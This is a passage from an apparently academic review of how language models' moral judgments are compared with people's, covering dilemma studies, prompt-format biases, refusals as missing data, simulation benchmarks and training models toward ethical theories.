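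Weights fitted to a whole population can also misdescribe every person in it. Suppose ten people would each sacrifice one person to save enough others, but they disagree about how many is enough. The first person requires two, the second four, and so on up to 20. Each of them applies their own threshold consistently. If a researcher pools their answers, the share who would act rises steadily from 10% to 100% as the number saved increases from two to 20. The fitted model then describes a hesitant person who becomes gradually more willing to act, but all ten people switch abruptly from no to yes.

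Differences between people could also explain the line-cutting results. Awad and colleagues point out that the acceptability of cutting varies by degrees, and treat this as a hint that people aren't using a simple rule. But each participant answered only yes or no, so a graded average could also come from people who follow different simple rules. In *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey found such differences in a game about trust, where different participants consistently used different moral strategies.

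The "human" routes in the study by Loreggia and colleagues are an even clearer case. The researchers built each route by starting at one corner and drawing every move at random from the pooled answers for the current square, so one stretch might come from cautious participants and the next from people in a hurry. The best-fitting setting, with 80% of attention on safety, may therefore describe no individual participant.

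Fitting a separate model to each person avoids this, but it requires many answers per person. A Moral Machine session has 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate the hybrid model's 22 weights. Researchers can reduce the number of weights or estimate each person's weights partly from other people's answers. In either case, they should hold out some of each person's choices and check whether that person's own model predicts those choices better than the population-wide model does.

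## Language models compared with human participants

A researcher who fits a model to people's choices can test it on choices left out of the fitting. This is rarely possible with a language model, because its developers trained it on vast amounts of text and seldom publish a full list of the sources. The text may include the dilemma, the published human answers and years of argument about both. Language models also differ from human participants in that their verdicts can change with the labels on the options, they sometimes decline to answer, and a hundred runs of one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people.

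### The early comparisons

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments on moral and legal judgment with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. For most of the experiments, they correlated each model's average answer in each condition with the human average. GPT-4's answers were generally closest to people's, but its correlation ranged from 0.96 in an experiment on deception to a statistically non-significant 0.58 in one on consent.

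The consent experiment described people who agreed to something after careful thought, people who could have thought carefully but didn't, and people who were incapable of it. Human participants considered consent at least as valid when a capable person hadn't thought things through as when they had. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 all rated it less valid. (The models' answer is arguably closer to the standard view in law and medical ethics, that consent has to be autonomous.)

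A model's answers could also correlate highly with people's but change differently between conditions. People judge a risk as greater once they know that it led to harm, but this effect shrinks when they see the good and bad outcomes side by side. Llama 2 showed a larger effect on most of the questions when it saw both outcomes, yet its answers in that experiment had a correlation of 0.82 with people's.

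The models also tended to exaggerate patterns in human judgments. In one experiment, the chairman of a company makes a decision that harms the environment in one version of the story and helps it in the other. People tend to say that he intentionally caused the harm but not the help. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro gave those answers every time.

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with people on dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Each model judged between 10,000 and 50,000 scenarios. The two GPT models had the feature weights closest to people's, although GPT-4's preferences were often stronger. PaLM 2 was furthest from people and had a slight tendency to save the smaller group.

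### Familiar cases and new ones

Almeida and colleagues note that their models matched people even in two experiments that were very recent or still in manuscript, so agreement doesn't seem to depend on the models having seen the material before. This evidence is decent but not conclusive, because drafts often circulate online before publication.

Writing a new case is a better safeguard. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency to blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same crash. They first used published crash stories, then wrote their own. In their story, a car suddenly changes lanes, and a supermarket's driver or fully automated vehicle swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. In November 2023, 259 Chinese participants rated the blame from 1 to 10, and the researchers ran 234 chat sessions with each of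 two models.

| | Blame for human driver | Blame for machine | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 3.05 |

People and both models blamed the machine more than the human driver, so the models can't simply have been repeating published answers to this story. They may still have applied a familiar pattern, because the new story resembles the published ones and many texts express distrust of driverless cars. The comparison between drivers is also uneven, because the question about the machine asked how far "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" were to blame, while the question about the human driver left out the supermarket.

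The last column shows why effect sizes are misleading here. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers. GPT-3.5 favoured the human driver less than people did, but its d is more than twice theirs because its answers varied so little. If GPT-4's answers had varied as much as people's, its d would have been about 1.2 instead of 3.05. The difference in rating points is therefore a better basis for comparison.

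Models and people may also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Researchers had suggested that people judge driverless cars harshly because they see the cars' actions as more intentional. In three of the four published American stories that Chu and colleagues tested, both models rated the driverless car's action as less intentional than the human driver's. If perceived intention explains the human bias, the models' bias must have a different cause.

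### What the format of the question changes

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated the Moral Machine comparison and found a flaw in its design. Each scenario had two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", but the program that generated the scenarios distributed features unevenly between them. In scenarios about group size, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group 75% of the time. A program that always answered "Case 1" would appear to favour saving more people, with a weight of 0.5.

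The flaw can't fully explain GPT-4's results, because GPT-4 favoured both larger groups and humans over pets. A model that habitually chose Case 1 would tend to save larger groups but also pets over humans, and one that habitually chose Case 2 would do the opposite. Llama 2 was much less robust than GPT-4. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama 2's apparent preferences reversed.

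They then balanced the scenarios and tested four open models with 16 versions of the prompt that differed in details such as the labels, the order of the options and the punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6% of scenarios. The other three did so in 1.3% or fewer.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are incapable of moral reasoning in dilemmas. That conclusion seems too strong for the largest model, because requiring 16 identical answers sets a demanding standard. People gave their usual answer to the evenly divided kidney pair 86% of the time. Someone that consistent would give 16 identical answers only about 9% of the time, if their lapses were independent.

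The results for individual features are more useful. In scenarios where only the choice between humans and pets mattered, Llama 3.1 70B's answers changed in 4% of cases when the two outcomes swapped places, but in 54% when the prompt listed Case 2 before Case 1. The model seems to have had a real preference that one unusual layout disrupted. Its answers about gender changed in 60–89% of cases, depending on the prompt. Each figure is the share of cases in which three answers were not all the same, which would be 75% if the model answered at random. The model therefore had little or no stable preference between men and women.

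Format still affects much newer models. Huang (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, on 20 established dilemmas in 1.35 million trials for *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The study builds on a 2025 finding by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that models often give the same answer when asked whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it. Such framing also affects people, but much less.

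Huang measured how much a model's support for the option with the better outcome depends on whether supporting it requires a "yes" or a "no". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, support was 91 percentage points lower when it required a "yes". Huang also varied which answer came first, and attributed 70 of those points to the word and 21 to the order of the answers.

With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly free of this bias when it answered "yes" or "no". The difference was only 8 points and could have been due to chance. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced everything else, the model favored the affirmative verdict, whether that meant approving or opposing. This bias measured 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In the yes-or-no format, a tendency to avoid the word "yes" had probably cancelled it out.

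In a study that asks each question once, either bias could create or hide agreement between the models and people. Despite these biases, the models seem to have fairly stable leanings. When Huang let them state a decision in their own words and had another model classify it, the classified decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings of the same options on numerical scales.

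Averaging over several formats, a common remedy, can produce a pattern that appears in none of the separate sets of answers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, choose the worse of two moral violations. The violations covered seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and not causing physical harm. Each model judged six sets of stories, ranging from more to less severe, with each pair presented in both orders.

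The averaged answers from four of the five models gave a consistent ranking of the principles, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study also ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But only 36 of the 60 separate sets of answers fitted any consistent ranking, even when Wasson and colleagues counted just the more likely choice in each pair. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averaged answers matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

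Some variation between sets is reasonable because the stories differed. The order of two stories shouldn't matter, but reversing it changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. This count includes small changes, such as two neighbouring principles swapping ranks, but one of Grok's rankings reversed almost completely. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

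### Missing answers

Refusals were a serious problem in the early comparisons. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose one of the two cases about 95% of the time, and the small version of Llama 2 did so about 80% of the time. A larger version of Llama 2 almost never chose, so the study left it out. Almeida and colleagues dropped Claude 2.1 from their main analysis of the sexual consent experiment because it gave no valid answers.

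Invalid answers are now much less common in tests of this kind. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave valid answers more than 99% of the time. But some topics still lead to invalid answers, and Huang had to analyse two dilemmas about veterinary care separately for this reason.

When a model refuses to answer a dilemma, researchers can discard the refusal or press for an answer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a standard follow-up prompt that asked the model to choose one of the options. This puts the model in the same position as people who have to choose, though its answer might differ from one given without pressure. Discarding refusals is riskier because the refused dilemmas may be exactly those where the model's answers would differ from people's.

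Missing answers can make a large difference to a model's score, as Shafiei and colleagues' results on 100 everyday dilemmas show. The models matched the human vote in 62–88% of cases, and GPT-OSS-20B scored highest. But the standard error reported for that score implies that it covers only 59 dilemmas. When the prompt left out the consequences of each option, GPT-OSS-20B's score covered about 95 dilemmas and fell to 81%, slightly below Gemini 3 Flash's. The change of prompt may explain part of the drop, but it moved the scores of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o by less than two points.

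### Repeated runs and human disagreement

Many studies run a model dozens of times and treat each run as a participant. The runs differ only because the model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature above its default because the default produced so little variation, but its answers still usually varied less than people's.

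Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared human and model answers to 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits, number of dependents, or some combination of these. About 17% of human answers went against the more common choice. The researchers ran each model 60 times, and between 0.2% and 6.2% of a model's answers went against its own more common choice. When they added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and the models rarely did.

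Low variation would matter less if the models consistently made the same choices as most people. They mostly did when the patients differed only in age or drinking habits. But Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose patients with fewer dependents, while most people chose those with more.

The models did worse when features conflicted. In another comparison, 289 participants generally gave age priority over drinking habits, while many of the models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. On the contested pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' study, most models often favoured the patient most people had rejected.

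Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge the objection that comparing many runs of one model with many different people is unfair. They reply that they aren't treating the model as a population. If a hospital consulted a single model about many patients, the model's pattern of answers would be what mattered, and the public could reasonably ask whether that pattern reflects disagreements among its members.

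This is a good reason to make the comparison, but it doesn't make the runs independent participants. Additional runs give a more precise estimate of one model's probabilities without adding new points of view. Even a model that matches the human percentages on every dilemma can fail to reproduce how each person's answers are related across dilemmas. Suppose half of people accept the harm in each of two similar dilemmas, and the same people accept it both times. A model that accepts it in half of its runs on each dilemma matches both percentages. But nothing carries over between separate runs, so the model's answers to the two dilemmas would agree only half the time, while each person's always agree.

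A model might avoid this problem if it could represent one person's views at a time. Dickerson and colleagues gave models examples of a person's choices, but the models still failed to reproduce that person's preferences.

### Changing the case

Altered cases test whether an agent's verdicts change when people's do. They also reduce the problem of memorisation, because a remembered answer to the original case won't help if the change matters.

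Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas and up to three variations of each (explicit benefits, vivid suffering and close relationships). To limit the effects of format, they asked about each version in three ways, with the options in both orders, ten times each. The variations made nearly all the models more willing to break rules, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. How often a model follows rules in a fixed set of cases is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a more emotional or personal version.

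Sauter and Schirmer's comparison with people covered only 20 dilemmas. To measure agreement on the original versions, they classed a dilemma as "rule-violating" if more than 60% of answers favoured breaking the rule, "rule-adhering" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. Agreement is the share of dilemmas that people's answers and the model's answers placed in the same category.

Sorting answers into bands, including one for divided opinion, gives a model credit when its answers are split on the same dilemmas as people's, which a majority label can't do. But the boundaries between bands are arbitrary. If 59% of people and 61% of a model's answers favour breaking the rule, they count as disagreeing, while 61% and 100% count as agreeing.

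Sauter and Schirmer list the best-aligned model from each provider. The last three columns give the correlation between the human and model rankings of the cases by size of shift:

| Model | Agreement on original cases | Explicit benefits | Vivid suffering | Close relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
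| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Sauter and Schirmer describe agreement and human-like shifts as "largely detached". OpenHermes's results fit this description, but GPT-4o-mini did well on both. With 20 cases, only three of the 18 correlations are large enough to distinguish from zero. The results show that high agreement doesn't guarantee human-like shifts, but they are too noisy to establish that the two are unrelated.

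Most models shifted furthest when the benefits were explicit, while people shifted furthest for close relationships. The human result is also uncertain, because people's average shifts for relationships and benefits differed by 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance if about 33 people saw each version.

### Small changes in wording

Schröder and colleagues made a harder test by changing a few words of a scenario so that its meaning changed completely. Their 374 participants rated either the original or the reworded versions of 30 scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). In one scenario, someone works on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. When "wrongfully" became "rightfully", the average human rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. In another, someone cuts off a local elder's beard to "shame" him.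 When "shame" became "shave", the human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini still gave −3.82.

The test included Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Its developers said it could predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

| | Average shift after rewording | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
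|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The correlation of 0.53 on the reworded scenarios is only slightly higher than a model would have achieved by ignoring the changes. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original scenarios correlated 0.52 with people's ratings of the reworded ones.

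Centaur's responses shifted just over half as much as people's did, and it did no better than the Llama model it was built from, so its training on human responses gave it no visible advantage here. Schröder and colleagues also report Bowers and colleagues' argument that Centaur had not been given difficult tests, that it can behave in ways no human mind could because it lacks human cognitive limits, and that it is unclear how to extract a psychological theory from it.

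Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning. The results for GPT-4o-mini fit this conclusion well, but not perfectly. Its rating rose by 2.4 points when someone set traps for rats instead of stray cats, less than the human rise of 4.0.

The drop in correlation makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. People's averages for the reworded scenarios were closer together, so errors of the same size lower the correlation more. Some of the scenarios were also bizarre, such as one about closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". The average shifts aren't affected by how close together people's averages were, and they still show a large gap between people and models. But all the underlying language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment can't show how much 2026 models would shift.

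Training on human choices can work well when the test resembles the training data. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 kidney decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more from the same people. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a much simpler program fitted to the same choices, reached 78%, so knowledge from general text gave Qwen no advantage. Training also taught the models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on decisions where the person had made a choice.

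### The case for simulation

Defenders of simulation can accept many of these results, because they don't need a model to replace people everywhere. To find where simulation works, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models in *SIMBENCH* on 20 datasets of human answers, including Moral Machine decisions, opinion surveys and economic choices. They obtained a probability for every possible answer instead of running a model many times. Models trained to follow instructions output the percentages directly. A single response describes the whole group, so this method avoids treating each run as a person.

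The score measures how much closer the model's prediction is to the human answers than an even split between the options would be:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / even split's distance from people)

The distance is total variation distance. If 80% of people choose A and 20% choose B, an even split misses by 0.30. A model that predicts 95% and 5% misses by 0.15, so it scores 50. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the even split's average distance over the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero when people are evenly split.)

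The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, but extra reasoning before answering didn't help. Hu and colleagues reasonably consider this a real but modest ability, and they don't regard any of the models as a reliable general-purpose simulator.

Training models to follow instructions may explain their low variation. This training improved their predictions on questions where people largely agree but worsened them where people are divided. It helped models do what the prompt asked, but it also made them concentrate their probability on fewer answers. That concentration harms predictions most on questions that divide people, which include many moral dilemmas.

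Other supporters, including Dillion and colleagues, who reported the correlation of 0.95, recommend simulation for piloting scenarios and refining hypotheses before a study with people. Schröder and colleagues also accept pilot testing, but against going further they cite the objection that if researchers have to check every simulation against human data, they could just use the human data. Checking a sample of cases and simulating the rest could still save a lot of work, but only if the remaining cases resemble the sample in the ways that matter to people. Two cases can differ in those ways even when the only change in wording is between "wrongfully" and "rightfully".

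Predicting people's answers is also a different task from judging as they do. A model could correctly predict that 51% of people would push the man off the footbridge and still answer "don't push" every time it is asked for its own verdict. A high score on SimBench would show that the model predicts human judgments well, but a researcher validating it as a moral decision agent still has to test its own verdicts.

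## Whether an agent can be given an ethical orientation

The counting agent is consequentialist because its designer gave it a consequentialist rule. Researchers also call an agent consequentialist if they trained it toward consequentialism or classified its answers as consequentialist afterwards. What we can predict from the label depends on how the agent got it.

An agent's verdicts are easiest to predict when it has a built-in rule, because anyone who knows the rule can work them out. Knowing only that an agent is "consequentialist" is less useful, because one consequentialist agent might count deaths and another years of life. In *Can Generative AI Co-Evolve with Human Guidance and Display Non-Utilitarian Moral Behavior?*, Lahoz-Beltra (2026) had ChatGPT help write utilitarian, Christian, Islamic and East Asian "moral machines". Each program combines weighted values into a score or a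 probability. Two programmers could give a "Christian" agent different weights and get different verdicts, so predicting its verdicts requires knowing the weights.

When researchers train an agent toward an ethical theory, the theory's label describes their goal, and they still have to test how far the training carries over to new cases. If the label is based on the agent's past answers, they can predict from it only that the agent will answer similar questions similarly.

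### Training toward a theory

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, on ambiguous scenarios with two possible actions. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and picked an action under each framework. On scenarios left out of training, Qwen's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

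These gains are not shares of cases. The score compares the theories with one another:

score for a theory = exp(its agreement / τ) / sum of exp(agreement / τ) over all three theories

Suppose a model agrees with the utilitarian labels 90% of the time and with each other theory's labels 75% of the time. Its utilitarian score is 0.37 if τ is 1, but 0.91 if τ is 0.05. The labels for different theories were also strongly correlated. As a result, many scenarios can't distinguish a utilitarian from a deontologist. The gains are still good evidence that a model can learn to apply a theory to new cases as Claude would, but they don't show that human utilitarians would choose the same actions.

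Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, took their theories from economics. They trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each on 400 artificial examples of a game in which two players, one after the other, cooperate or defect. In the "rational" agent's examples, the player maximised its own expected payoff. In the "moral" agent's examples, the player gave equal weight to that payoff and to what it would get if the other player followed the same strategy. The second consideration derives from Kant's principle of acting only on rules that everyone could follow.

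In one set of payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 81, while a player who responds to cooperation by defecting gets 90 and leaves the other with 34. The rational agent should therefore defect when it moves second after the other player has cooperated. But if both players cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each would average (90 + 34) / 2 = 62 over the two roles. This is less than the 81 from mutual cooperation, so the moral agent should return the cooperation.

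Neither set of examples mentioned cars, trolleys or deaths, and neither encoded consequentialism or deontology as psychologists use the terms. The rational agent follows a form of egoism. The moral agent also calculates payoffs, but for a rule that both players follow.

Lu and colleagues then gave both agents, and the original GPT-4o, dilemmas about self-driving cars, with 200 sessions per agent in each study. They call this the Moral Machine experiment, but the human answers came from 182 people in earlier surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, not from the 40 million decisions collected on the Moral Machine website. In the first dilemma, a car can swerve and kill its passenger or stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. In the second, 20 pedestrians are at risk, and the respondent is in the car with a family member or a coworker. The last four rows give the average willingness to buy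 each kind of car, from 0 to 100.

| | People | Original GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerving is moral, respondent is the passenger | 79% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Buy a car that saves the most lives, with family | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Buy a car that saves the most lives, with coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Buy a car that protects passengers, with family | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
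| Buy a car that protects passengers, with coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

All three agents always said that swerving was moral, so their verdicts on the first dilemma can't show that the training gave them different orientations. Their answers to the purchase questions did differ. The moral agent treated family and coworkers almost alike, while the rational agent was much less willing to buy the life-saving car when a relative was aboard. People were more willing to buy the car that protects its passengers than the one that saves the most lives, but none of the agents reproduced this preference.

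The label "rational" did not predict the agent's choices in a new setting, even though training had clearly changed them. Lu and colleagues consider the change consistent with self-interest, but a self-interested agent riding in the car should want the version that protects passengers, and this agent was almost completely unwilling to buy it. Its training payoffs also contained nothing about relatives.

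The agent also answered only 0 or 100, so its average of 20 does not mean that it was weakly willing to buy in any session. The standard deviation of 40.1 is possible only if it answered 100 in 40 of the 200 sessions and 0 in the other 160. All the sessions used a single trained version of one model, so they can't show whether repeating the training would produce the same pattern.

### Labels based on answers

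*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* tested the common assumption that AI systems favour consequentialist choices. Barabadi and colleagues gave 12 scenarios to ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet. In earlier studies, 1,675 Iranian bilinguals had answered the same scenarios, either in their first language, Persian, or in a second language, usually English.

In the three-option trolley case described earlier, both models flipped the switch, while people most often chose to do nothing. A consequentialist agent that counted lives would have pushed instead, because as the paper describes the case, pushing saves five people and the switch saves only three. When the footbridge case offered only pushing or doing nothing, both models refused to push, as did 63% of the people who answered in Persian and 65% of those who answered in English. Yet both models would take their own son off a ventilator to save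 five other patients, which 55.5% of people accepted.

The models also refused to keep money from a lost wallet, lie on a resume or have lunch with a judge to win a case. The study counts these refusals as deontological, but a consequentialist would usually refuse too, because these acts mainly benefit the person who does them.

Barabadi and colleagues conclude that the models' choices depend on the context. This conclusion reasonably rejects the claim that the models always choose the better outcome, since one clear counterexample is enough, but the study can't rule out a tendency in that direction. It tested two models and lists a single answer from each for cases such as the footbridge. If a model answers "no" once, the 95% confidence interval for how often it would answer "yes" runs from 0% to 97.5%. When the researchers tested newer versions, ChatGPT made the same choices 82.4% of the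 time and Claude 70.6%. They had also reordered the options, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the new versions.

The wording of a question can also change which ethical orientation a model appears to have. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o endorsed pulling the trolley lever in 14% of replies when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and in 99% when asked whether pulling it is morally permissible. Most of the other replies to the first question were refusals or gave no clear answer, so the low figure doesn't indicate a deontological commitment. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man under either wording.

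Even tests of how models respond to consequences can give opposite labels. *Right vs. Right* (2024) added good or bad consequences to the available actions and counted how often models changed their choice. Larger models changed less, which *Right vs. Right* interprets as a leaning toward deontology. In Sauter and Schirmer's study, some of the larger commercial models completely reversed their answers when the consequences were explicit, for example about banning a controversial social media user, while people shifted only moderately. Sauter and Schirmer call these models "hyper-utilitarian". The studies used different models and cases, but the measure in *Right vs. Right* is also flawed, because the program that always answers "act" would never change its choice and would therefore count as deontological.

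In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) classified models by the reasons the models gave. They wrote 640 self-driving-car dilemmas and had another model sort the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. The score is the consequentialist share of reasons minus the deontological share, so it runs from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist).

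The models' reasons averaged 0.23 when they chose first and explained afterwards, and 0.05 when they reasoned first. An average of 0.05 means that the reasoning before a decision was almost evenly divided between consequentialist and deontological reasons, although Samway and colleagues describe it as mostly deontological. Reasoning first raised the models' score for saving the larger group from 0.64 to 0.79, so they gave fewer consequentialist reasons but made more consequentialist choices.

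The categories help explain this. "Egalitarianism", the idea that all lives have equal value, counts as deontological, but models that appealed to it more often also tended to save the larger group. Someone who values all lives equally has a good reason to act to save five people.

Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the two groups differed in size than when they were equal. Saving more lives can't be a reason when the groups are the same size, so a researcher could make any of these models look more deontological by adding cases with equal groups. Whether a model is labeled consequentialist or deontological therefore depends partly on which cases are in the test.

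### Human scales applied to models

Process dissociation and the CNI model separate concern for outcomes from concern for rules, so they might offer a better label. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six language models the CNI dilemmas and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Each model answered alone and after discussion among two or three copies of itself. Discussion made all six models more accepting of direct harm that benefits more people, an effect also found in human groups.

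In its main results, the study explains the change by comparing acceptability ratings across types of dilemma instead of reporting fitted values of C, N and I. Averaged over the models, groups' ratings differed significantly from those of single models only in dilemmas where acting both had the better outcome and respected the norm. Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, which also drives the effect in people.

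The CNI model doesn't support that interpretation. For the person in the earlier example, with a C of 0.3, an N of 0.5 and an I of 0.6, raising C to 0.4 would increase the probability of acting from 79% to 82% in these cases, but from 44% to 52% where the norm forbids the beneficial action. Greater sensitivity to consequences should therefore have had a larger effect on the dilemmas where the study found no significant overall change.

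The Oxford scale results are also hard to summarise in one label, because discussion moved all six models toward one part of utilitarianism and away from the other. The estimated effects on impartial beneficence and instrumental harm had opposite signs in every model, and both effects were significant in three. The direction of the shift is unclear, because the text reports that impartial beneficence rose overall, but the listed estimates show it falling in five models.

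The arithmetic of process dissociation would work on a thousand runs of one model, unless the model always chose the better outcome, which would leave D undefined. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had to exclude five participants from its experiments with people for this reason. The problem could be much more common with models, because their answers vary so little.

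It is less clear what the fitted numbers would mean. Suppose, for illustration, that a model rejects harm in 95% of congruent runs and 20% of incongruent ones, so its U is 0.75 and its D is 0.80. The researcher then doubles the temperature, which makes the answers more random. If the model answers with a single word and has the same probabilities on every dilemma of the same type, the rejection rates become about 81% and 33%. U falls to 0.48 and D to 0.64, although the model hasn't changed. A measured preference for inaction could be equally misleading, because a model that avoids the word "yes" would appear reluctant to act.

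Process dissociation can also give the same scores to very different models. One might accept the harm in half of its runs on every dilemma, while another always accepts it in the same half of the dilemmas. Only the second model's answers would be predictable. Repeated runs can reveal this difference, but a researcher who reports only U and D omits it.

For people, the parameters get much of their meaning from other evidence, such as how they change under cognitive load and how they relate to psychopathy. Repeated runs of one model provide no differences between individuals to study in this way. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even stable answers describe a model's behaviour only under a particular prompt and settings. Lu and colleagues treat the preference weights they fitted to their agents' games as compact summaries of behaviour without a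 direct psychological meaning. It seems right to read U, D, C, N and I the same way for a language model, at least until someone shows that they predict its answers elsewhere.

### Matching agents with people

If an orientation label means the same thing for agents and people, it should help predict which people an agent agrees with. A consequentialist agent should predict consequentialists' judgments better than deontologists' judgments, and a deontological agent should do the reverse.

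Imagine a test in which outcomes and rules conflict in half of the cases and favour the same option in the other half. Where they agree, both agents choose that option, and so do 90% of people in each group. Where they conflict, consequentialists choose the better outcome 70% of the time and deontologists follow the rule 80% of the time. The agents would then match these shares of people's verdicts (all the numbers are invented):

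| | Consequentialist people | Deontological people |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist agent | 80% | 55% |
| Deontological agent | 60% | 85% |

Each agent predicts its own group better than it predicts the other group, and better than the other agent does. Both comparisons are necessary. If the consequentialist agent scored 80% on consequentialists and 65% on deontologists, while the deontological agent scored 85% and 70%, the consequentialist agent would do better with its own group. But the deontological agent would predict both groups better, which would suggest that the consequentialists were just easier to predict.

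The researcher has to classify people using different questions from those in the test. Otherwise, the researcher would label people consequentialists for accepting harm, then credit the agent for giving the same answers. The test also needs cases where following a moral rule requires action. In ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, a program that always acts would predict consequentialists better than deontologists without considering outcomes.

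Errors in classifying people would make the effect look smaller. If a fifth of each group had the wrong label, the consequentialist agent's scores would move from 80% and 55% to 75% and 60%. A weak result could therefore come from a poor questionnaire or a poorly labelled agent.

None of the studies described here has run this test. Lu and colleagues compared their agents with people as a single group, and An and Du compared theirs with labels written by Claude. Lyu and colleagues came closest. They built a deontological and a utilitarian agent from GPT-4o and measured 124 people's U and D with 20 dilemmas, but they wanted to know whether the agents would influence people. A week later, each participant discussed the same dilemmas with one of the agents. The deontological agent raised people's D and the utilitarian agent raised their U, and both effects were still present after two weeks.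 (Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier verdicts.)

Because of this influence, a matched test must also collect people's answers before they talk to the agent. Lyu and colleagues had such answers from the first session. They could have used half of the dilemmas to classify each person, then compared the person's verdicts on the other half with both agents' verdicts, although using only ten dilemmas would misclassify many people.

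## Comparing reasons as well as verdicts

Two people may both refuse to push the man off the footbridge, one because it would use him as a means and the other because the thought of doing it is unbearable. Measures of agreement between verdicts give these two people the same score. Asking for their reasons would reveal the difference, provided that people and agents state the reasons that actually led to their verdicts.

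### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues collected reasons as well as verdicts on their 500 cases. The cases came from ETHICS, an existing set of short moral questions, with 100 each on commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Three people from a pool of five judged each case. The seven language models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models. In the first three areas, people and models chose their reasons from the same fixed lists, so the researchers could count how often each reason came up.

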